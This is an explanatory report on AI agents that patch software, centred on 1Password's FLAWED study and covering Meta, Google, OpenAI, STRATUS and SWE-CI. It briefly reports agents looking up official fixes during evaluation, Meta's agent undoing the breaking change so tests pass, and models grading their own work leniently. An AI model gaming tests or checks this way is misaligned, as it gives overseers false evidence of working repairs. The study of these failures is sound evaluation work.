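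Kim and colleagues decided against using a model as judge to select patches in Team Atlanta's competition system, because a judge that waits for every agent can stall if one of them fails. Their system had to run for days with nobody to restart it, so it ranked its agents in advance and accepted the first patch that passed.

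## The 1Password study: patches written from right and wrong guidance

The repair agents in the earlier experiments mostly had accurate information about the defect, but a bug report can misidentify the cause or recommend a fix that doesn't work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how much such errors matter. They work at Off-by-1 Labs, a research group at the password-manager company 1Password. After other researchers criticised the study, the company revised its summary in October, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

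### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 patches

The vulnerabilities were in Linux, Chrome, the message broker ActiveMQ, the mail server Exim, the toolkit Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also chose only vulnerabilities whose official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

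The models were GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Each model attempted every combination of vulnerability, prompt and working mode 20 times.

2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 9 prompts × 3 modes × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The prompts differed in style, instructions, completeness and accuracy. A program called FLAWED (Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects) ran each attempt in its own container. A model then checked the agent's transcript for signs that the agent had looked up the official fix. This check removed 400 attempts and left 6,080. 1Password has released the program and all the patches, so a team can repeat the test on vulnerabilities it has already fixed.

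### Five outcomes

The study sorted patches into five classes, shown here with examples from the invented shop. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the share of patches in each class.

| Outcome | In the shop | Share of 6,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, no erroneous change in behaviour | The name goes to the database separately | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but behaviour wrongly changed | The letters-only filter | 20.1% |
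| Flaw not fixed | The exact-match guard | 49.3% |
| Flaw fixed, but new vulnerability added | The correct fix, plus a public log of searches | 2.3% |
| Flaw not fixed, and new vulnerability added | The exact-match guard, plus the public log | 2.2% |

The last three classes make up the 53.9% that 1Password counts as failures, though the rows may not sum to exactly that figure because they are rounded. A fix had to close every known route to the flaw, which is a stricter test than stopping one replayed attack.

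The service disruption rate closest to those in earlier sections comes from the first two rows:

20.1 ÷ (26.0 + 20.1) = 44% of complete fixes changed behaviour

Including the fixes that added a vulnerability would lower this to 42%. The 44% is better for comparing studies than the 20.1%, which also depends on how often the models fixed the flaw at all.

At 44%, the rate is above PatchBench's average of 31% and within the 31% to 51% for applications built around language models.

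### What the patches changed

1Password gives three examples of erroneous changes. Some patches subtly altered how a program parses expressions, and some rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Others replaced an *allowlist*, which permits only the items on it, with a *denylist*, which permits everything except the items on it.

The last of these doesn't necessarily remove anything users rely on. Suppose the shop lets clerks sort orders by date, name or total, and refuses any other column. A patch that refuses only the password column leaves all three sorts working, but it also lets a clerk sort by card number. The 44% therefore includes some changes that disrupt no one. Like RvB's rate, it omits any disruption from patches that left the flaw open.

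Many of the fixes were also fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and make it run code. The correct fix was to switch to a restricted evaluator, but both models often *escaped* selected characters instead, marking them as plain text. In the shop example, this would be like putting a backslash before each quotation mark and still pasting names into the query.

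Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that 37.5% of successful fixes were fragile. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, only 17% of all patches were robust repairs.

### Right and wrong guidance

The August reports and the October summary give different figures for the effect of guidance.

| Guidance | "Fix-success" rate, August | Clean fixes, October |
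|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | – |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 15% |

TechRadar reported that 26% of patches fully resolved the issue and that proper guidance raised the success rate to 65%. The 65% can't be a clean-fix rate, so comparing it with the 26% doesn't show that good guidance more than doubles the share of clean fixes. Only two of the nine prompts recommended the wrong fix. If the clean-fix rate had been 15.2% with those two and at least 50.4% with the others, the overall rate would have been at least 43%, not 26%. The August figures evidently also count patches that fixed the flaw but changed behaviour.

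That makes the October figure for wrong guidance puzzling. If 15.2% of patches written from wrong guidance fixed the flaw and 15% were clean fixes, almost none of the fixes changed behaviour, compared with 44% of fixes overall. It seems more likely that 1Password reused the August figure in a comparison of clean fixes. If so, the true clean-fix rate with wrong guidance is below 15%, and guidance matters more than the October comparison suggests.

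If the August and October figures for correct guidance cover the same prompts, about half of the fixes written from correct guidance were not clean. That would mean correct guidance helped the models close the flaw but did not help them avoid causing problems elsewhere in the program. Underhill reports that more detailed prompts similarly raised the fix-success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but barely reduced the number of new vulnerabilities.

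Wrong guidance lowered the fix-success rate by 35 percentage points compared with no guidance, while correct guidance raised it by 15. The models often followed wrong guidance even when their own test runs contradicted it. The researchers therefore advise developers not to pass on guidance they are unsure of. The checker's findings in Wynter's experiment helped agents partly because the violations it located were real.

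### Three ways of working

In *one-shot patching*, the agent writes a patch without building or running the code. In *validator-assisted iteration*, it can test and revise the patch. In *free-form exploration*, the agent investigates without a set procedure.

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reanalysed the published data in September. It is an interested party because it writes patches with AI agents in Patch the Planet, a joint project with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper criticises one of those patches. It kept only the attempts in which agents could run code and were not told to apply the wrong fix. Of the 3,067 patches that remained, 2,634 (86%) blocked the attack that the researchers had supplied.

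Blocking that attack was much easier than repairing the program properly. The whole study produced only about 1,581 clean fixes (26.0% of 6,080), so at least about 1,053 of the 2,634 patches (40%) changed behaviour, left another route open or added a vulnerability. Because the reanalysis doesn't separate these faults, it can't show whether running the code reduced service disruption.

There is reason to doubt that it did. FLAWED can give an agent test scripts, but they check only for the vulnerability, not for the program's normal functions. The researchers also told agents with a working attack to stop once their patch defeated it. Like the shop's agent with attack-only feedback, these agents had little reason to look for damage elsewhere.

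Being able to run commands also made cheating easier. One-shot patches made up a third of all attempts but 36% of those left after 400 were excluded, which implies that nearly all the excluded attempts came from the other two modes.

### Models grading models

The two models did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it separately. The two verdicts counted equally, so if Claude judged a patch clean and GPT-5.5 judged that it wrongly changed behaviour, half the patch counted towards each class. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the verdicts because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work.

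The two models classified 36.8% of the patches differently. When people reviewed a sample, they chose the same class as the model that wrote the patch in 65.9% of cases, and their judgement of whether the original flaw was gone matched the model's in 87.7%. In about 22% of cases, then, the two judgements matched on the flaw but differed on what else the patch had done. The split between clean and behaviour-changing fixes, on which the 44% depends, is therefore less reliable than the overall fix rate.

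Known grading errors point in both directions:

- **Intended changes marked as faults.** In ActiveMQ, 8% of verdicts penalised a change in behaviour that the correct fix required. This makes disruption look more common than it was.
- **A faulty reference.** The official Linux fix contained an off-by-one error, a boundary set one position too far or too short. By comparing patches with the corrected version, the researchers found 248 that repeated the error, but the graders had caught only 24. Adding the missed ones would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.
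- **Moved flaws marked as fixed.** The Chrome flaw let the program use memory that it had already released. Many patches moved this mistake into another function, and the graders passed them as clean.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) accuses the company of publishing figures it knew to be wrong. The paper does disclose the Linux and Chrome errors, but the August summary left them out. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper overlooks relevant earlier work, including Meta's AutoPatchBench, and uses "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues.

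These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but the fix-success rate fell from 65% to 15%, which is too large a drop for noisy grading to explain. Team Atlanta has stronger evidence on how often a passing patch alters functionality, because its members read all 630 of their patches.

### Hard cases and default settings

Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% for the hardest vulnerability to 60% for the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which six vulnerabilities the researchers picked. Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points. With only six, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 49%, and writing more patches for the same vulnerabilities wouldn't narrow it much.

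Hoodlet defends the choice of vulnerabilities in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. He wanted severe vulnerabilities that defenders would hurry to fix, and new ones whose fixes the models couldn't have memorised. Those are good reasons, but the results still apply only to complex repairs.

Trail of Bits also objects to including the two prompts that recommended the wrong fix, which account for 22% of the data. Removing them would raise the clean-fix rate only from 26% to between 29% and 33%, depending on how many clean fixes those prompts produced.

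The models ran at their default effort settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, and the study didn't test higher ones. 1Password says it was modelling constraints developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken guidance, and acknowledges feedback that these may have held the agents back. Each attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so many teams could afford higher effort settings. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study also left out stronger models already available to some defenders, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

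### How often do people get it wrong?

The study has no comparison group of human developers. Trail of Bits provides some figures from its consulting work, in which it checks clients' fixes for the vulnerabilities it reported. Of 2,265 first fixes, 283 (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem. This figure can't serve as a human disruption rate because it doesn't count fixes that broke something else, and the developers knew the software and had detailed reports.

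For one bug, in the web server freenginx, an agent and the maintainer separately wrote patches that could crash the server process. The bug was that a small piece of Perl code could disappear before the server used it, and both patches kept that code alive for longer. But if a request timed out, the server discarded the request before the Perl code. Discarding the Perl code could then trigger an attempt to use the missing request, which caused the crash. Catching this would have required testing a request that ended early, which had nothing to do with the original bug.

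Trail of Bits also looked for later damage from its Patch the Planet work, in which engineers direct the agents and check their patches. Maintainers had merged 126 of its pull requests by mid-September. From later changes to the same files, Trail of Bits found that the patches had introduced at least ten functional bugs, as well as four faults in building, testing or releasing the software and one performance problem, which both the engineers and the maintainers had missed.

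### Anthropic's recommendation

1Password asked for advice from the companies whose models it had tested. Anthropic replied that developers can now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It recommended verifying patches by running the code, not just inspecting it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. As with RvB, such checks prevent disruption only if they cover legitimate use as well as attacks.

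Trail of Bits has published instructions for agents, called post-patch-validation, that require both kinds of test. The agent must write a check that fails on the old code and passes on the new, then try a different route to the same flaw. It must also compare behaviour that should have stayed the same, and treat a failed build as inconclusive. Trail of Bits wrote these instructions after the Patch the Planet work and hasn't reported how much disruption they prevent. 1Password says stronger verification would be useful to study next, and the FLAWED program could test it by giving the same prompts to agents with and without such checks.

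## Repair systems in use at Meta and Google, and rollback when a repair fails

Companies that use repair agents on their own software run several automatic checks on each patch, usually followed by human review. Some systems can also undo a repair that goes wrong. Meta has published figures for most of these steps, and Google for very few.

### Meta's agent for failing tests

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs ordinary bugs at Meta. It starts when a test fails in code that engineers have already merged. A rule-based program collects the error message and searches recent changes for the one that broke the test.

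The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, then works in a loop. At each step it writes a short piece of reasoning and picks one of 15 actions, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the failing test. It reads the result before picking the next action. After an edit, *static analysis* tools, which check code without running it, can also report errors.

Maddila and colleagues tested the value of this feedback on 123 past test failures that engineers had since fixed.

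| Feedback to the agent | Solve rate | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 28.5% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 11.8 |

Most of the rise in the solve rate from 28.5% to 42.3% came from the test results. Adding static analysis to them lowered the rate by only two tasks. Meta still chose the version with both because fewer runs hit an error (0.2% instead of 1.0%).

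The solve rate is the share of tasks in which the failing tests now pass, and the agent could run those tests while it worked. The rate doesn't measure disruption. Suppose a developer at the invented shop adds gift vouchers and accidentally breaks the search for Smith. If the agent removes the vouchers, the search test passes again and the task counts as solved.

Meta's agent did make such repairs. Engineers often complained that it had undone the change that broke a test, or edited the program, when it should have updated the test. Meta responded with a *revert validator*, which compares the agent's patch with the original change and fails the patch if it mostly reverses that change. The validator resembles Wynter's deletion check. Maddila and colleagues don't report how much the validator helped.

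### What Meta's engineers accepted

A patch has to pass three checks before an engineer sees it. The test that failed must now pass, a language model must judge the patch acceptable, and Meta's automatic build system must build and test the relevant parts of the codebase.

Maddila and colleagues had tuned the judge to keep bad patches away from engineers, but it let most of them through. Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches by hand, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 (39%) of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones. The 115 unacceptable patches it let through were 71% of everything it passed.

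From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes that had passed the checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published.

Not all of the other fixes were harmful. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 comments from engineers, and 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Another 19 described partly correct patches, which some engineers used as a starting point for their own fix. Another 11 were about the agent misunderstanding how Meta's software ran in production. One engineer pointed out that a patch would have removed a flag (a setting that switches behaviour on or off) that a program still used.

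That patch is a clear case of feature removal that the automatic checks missed and a person caught. The comments don't show how many other patches would have done similar damage, and Maddila and colleagues don't say how many of the 405 merged fixes engineers later had to revert.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender repairs security holes. According to Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, it passes a patch to human reviewers only if its automatic checks find that the patch:

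- fixes the root cause of the problem,
- works correctly,
- causes no regressions, and
- follows the project's style.

The agent can use a debugger, fuzzing and other analysis tools to find the root cause. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of its memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. PatchBench's agents often mishandled such bugs by adding a guard where the crash appeared.

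CodeMender can look for regressions by running the old and new versions of the code and comparing the results. A language model also reviews the differences between the two versions. In an example from Popa and Flynn, another model checks whether a rewritten function still does the same job. If this check finds a problem, CodeMender revises its code.

This comparison with the old program works very well for the automatic bounds checks that CodeMender also adds to code with no known bug. These include checks in parts of the image library libwebp, where ordinary images should look the same afterwards. The comparison is less reliable when a bug's correct fix changes the program's behaviour, as in mruby, where the old program gave a wrong answer.

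Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google hasn't said how many patches the researchers rejected or how many of the 72 later caused problems. CodeMender has since become a commercial product, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports.

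### How Chrome's security fixes ship

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how the Chrome browser team uses several agents to repair a security bug.

1. A fixing agent writes several candidate patches.
2. A critic agent chooses the best one. The two agents also work in a loop that imitates code review, with the critic checking that the patch works and follows Google's conventions.
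3. Other agents write tests for the fix and check that they work on the platforms Chrome supports.
4. A developer reviews the result.

Google's critic chooses among candidates, much like the selection that Team Atlanta tested, but Google doesn't report how often the critic chooses correctly. If the agents misunderstand what a function is for, they could also write a new test that accepts the broken behaviour, so the developer needs to review the test as well as the patch.

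If the vulnerability is severe enough, its fix can then go straight into the version of Chrome that most people use, which Google monitors for new crashes and regressions. Fixes normally take weeks to reach that version, and in the meantime attackers can study a published fix and exploit the vulnerability. To shorten the delay, the team is piloting two security releases a week. The faster schedule probably also leaves less time to notice that a fix has broken a feature before it reaches most users.

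Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Language models now write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, but the post doesn't say how many of the 1,072 fixes came from them.

### Is there a published revert rate?

The newsletter AppSec Santa pointed out in August 2026 that Google's post gives no count of reverted fixes or regressions. The newsletter's author found no published revert rate for AI-written security fixes and asked readers to send one.

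OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a campaign to find and repair vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. Its Codex agents wrote all the patches and tested them on running services, checking both the security fix and the effect on normal behaviour. OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

That is far below the 44% of complete fixes that wrongly changed behaviour in the 1Password study, but the two figures measure different things. 1Password's graders looked for changes in behaviour in patches for six difficult vulnerabilities. OpenAI counted fixes that somebody had decided to withdraw, and people had reviewed the consequential changes before they went live. A fix would still count as a success if it broke a rarely used function and nobody noticed, or if it broke something and was patched again instead of rolled back.

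OpenAI also doesn't say how many fixes it deployed, how long it monitored them, or why it rolled some back. The percentage could come from a single rollback in about 190 fixes. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other companies to measure whether deployed fixes close vulnerabilities faster "without breaking services", but the verification tool it lists for this stage checks only whether the original vulnerability is gone.

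A November 2026 survey, *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, graded the evidence for what AI systems can do at each stage of security work. Independent parties had confirmed the best results for finding vulnerabilities and proving they were real. The evidence on checking patches came mostly from the systems' developers, which made repair the least measured part of the work.

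The survey rates the evidence for automatic patch checking as weak, yet it places OpenAI's patch checking at expert level based on the company's 0.53% rollback rate. This seems too generous, because a low rollback rate can mean either that the fixes were good or that nobody noticed the bad ones.

### STRATUS: undoing a repair that makes things worse

Rollback can also be part of the repair loop. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in running cloud services. It mostly issues commands to restart, resize or reconfigure a service, and leaves the source code alone. One agent detects the failure and another diagnoses it, but neither may change anything. A third attempts a repair, and a fourth can undo it.

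The system needs a number for how badly the service is doing. Chen and colleagues define the severity μ of a state s as a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w<sub>1</sub> × alerts + w<sub>2</sub> × broken service agreements + w<sub>3</sub> × unhealthy machines

All three weights are positive. A service agreement is a promise to users, such as a maximum response time. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

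The repair agent works in groups of up to 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before the first command and measures the severity after the last. It keeps the changes only if the system hasn't crashed and

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

If a group of changes raises the severity, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Severity at the end of any group is therefore never higher than when STRATUS detected the failure. The rule does allow changes that achieve nothing, because it accepts equal severity.

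The paper illustrates the rule with plans like these.

| Plan | Severity during the plan | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Stop the service, upgrade it, restart it | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
| The same, but the new version is faulty | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

Suppose the third plan is to repair the shop's website, which runs as three identical copies. The repair agent stops all three, installs a new version and starts them again. The new version is faulty, so the severity doubles from 15 to 30. The undo agent works backwards through the commands, restoring the state it saved before each one, until the old version is running again. The repair agent can then try something else from the same starting point.

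In the meantime, the shop's customers would still have found the website closed. The intermediate severities that Chen and colleagues call hidden are hidden only from the other agents. The rule limits the damage left after a failed repair, and the cap of 20 commands only roughly limits how long an outage lasts.

#### Results with and without undo

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates failures in cloud services. The next-best agent solved 6. Chen and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of STRATUS to find out what undo contributed.

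| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Repeated attempts, no undo | 3 |
| Repeated attempts, with undo | 9 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small set, but the gap between 3 and 9 is large. With one attempt, STRATUS did worse than the best rival agent, so its advantage evidently came from undoing and retrying. This was slower, averaging about 14 minutes per problem, compared with under 4 for that rival.

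On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS cleared the simulated fault by restarting the affected part of the service. The researchers acknowledge that a restart wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

These are success rates for ending an outage. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that can't undo their actions can leave a service worse than they found it, but they don't report how often this happened.

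### Why rollback misses a missing feature

STRATUS can undo a bad repair only if the damage shows up in its measurements, and damage from the shop's letters-only filter might not. When a clerk searches for Smith-Jones, the filter could return a normal page that lists no orders. The server would be healthy, the page would load quickly and no alert would go off. If the original attack had been setting off an alert, the severity would fall after the patch, so under the rule STRATUS would keep the patch.

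Deleting the search page is easier to detect. Before it marks a failure as solved, STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, the components are healthy, and users' requests succeed. A request for the deleted page would return "page not found", which counts as an error, but the check would have to include a request for that page.

The shop could get more protection by adding failed test searches to the severity formula. An empty result for Smith-Jones would then raise the severity and trigger the undo, but only if someone had thought to include that name in the tests.

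Rollback also works less well when the damage is discovered late. If a clerk reports the missing orders after three weeks, the shop can reinstall the old search, but that brings back the injection flaw. Later changes may also depend on the patch. The shop needs a better patch, whereas after a failed upgrade it may need only the previous version.

Some effects cannot be undone. STRATUS forbids commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a program's own data and its interactions with the outside world are harder to restore. If a faulty version of the shop's website had refunded a hundred customers, reinstalling the old version would not recover the money.

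### SWE-CI: breakage over months of changes

Even a low rate of breakage adds up when an agent maintains the same program for months. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, the agent starts from an old version of a project and works toward a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 sets of changes later. Most of the work is therefore new development, with some repairs.

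Two agents work in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" changes the code to meet them. The tests then run again, and the next round starts from the resulting code, including any mistakes in it.

The *zero-regression rate* is the share of tasks in which no round breaks a test that had passed before. Most of the 18 models had a rate below 25%, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, had a rate above 50%. Newer models from each company scored higher on the benchmark's overall measure, so models released since March 2026 may well do better.

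These rates may be consistent with the much lower failure rates for single repairs. If a model has the same chance *p* of breaking something in each round, its chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. A zero-regression rate of 25% corresponds to a *p* of about 7%. In the Northwestern study, 3% to 5% of patches for security bugs failed the regression tests. At those rates, an agent would break something in roughly 46% to 64% of 20-round tasks.

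The calculation is only a rough guide, because rounds aren't independent and not every task needs all 20. A regression counts even if the agents repair it in the next round, which they often could, since the architect sees the failing test. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents break things along the way. A team that released the software after every round would pass each breakage on to its users.
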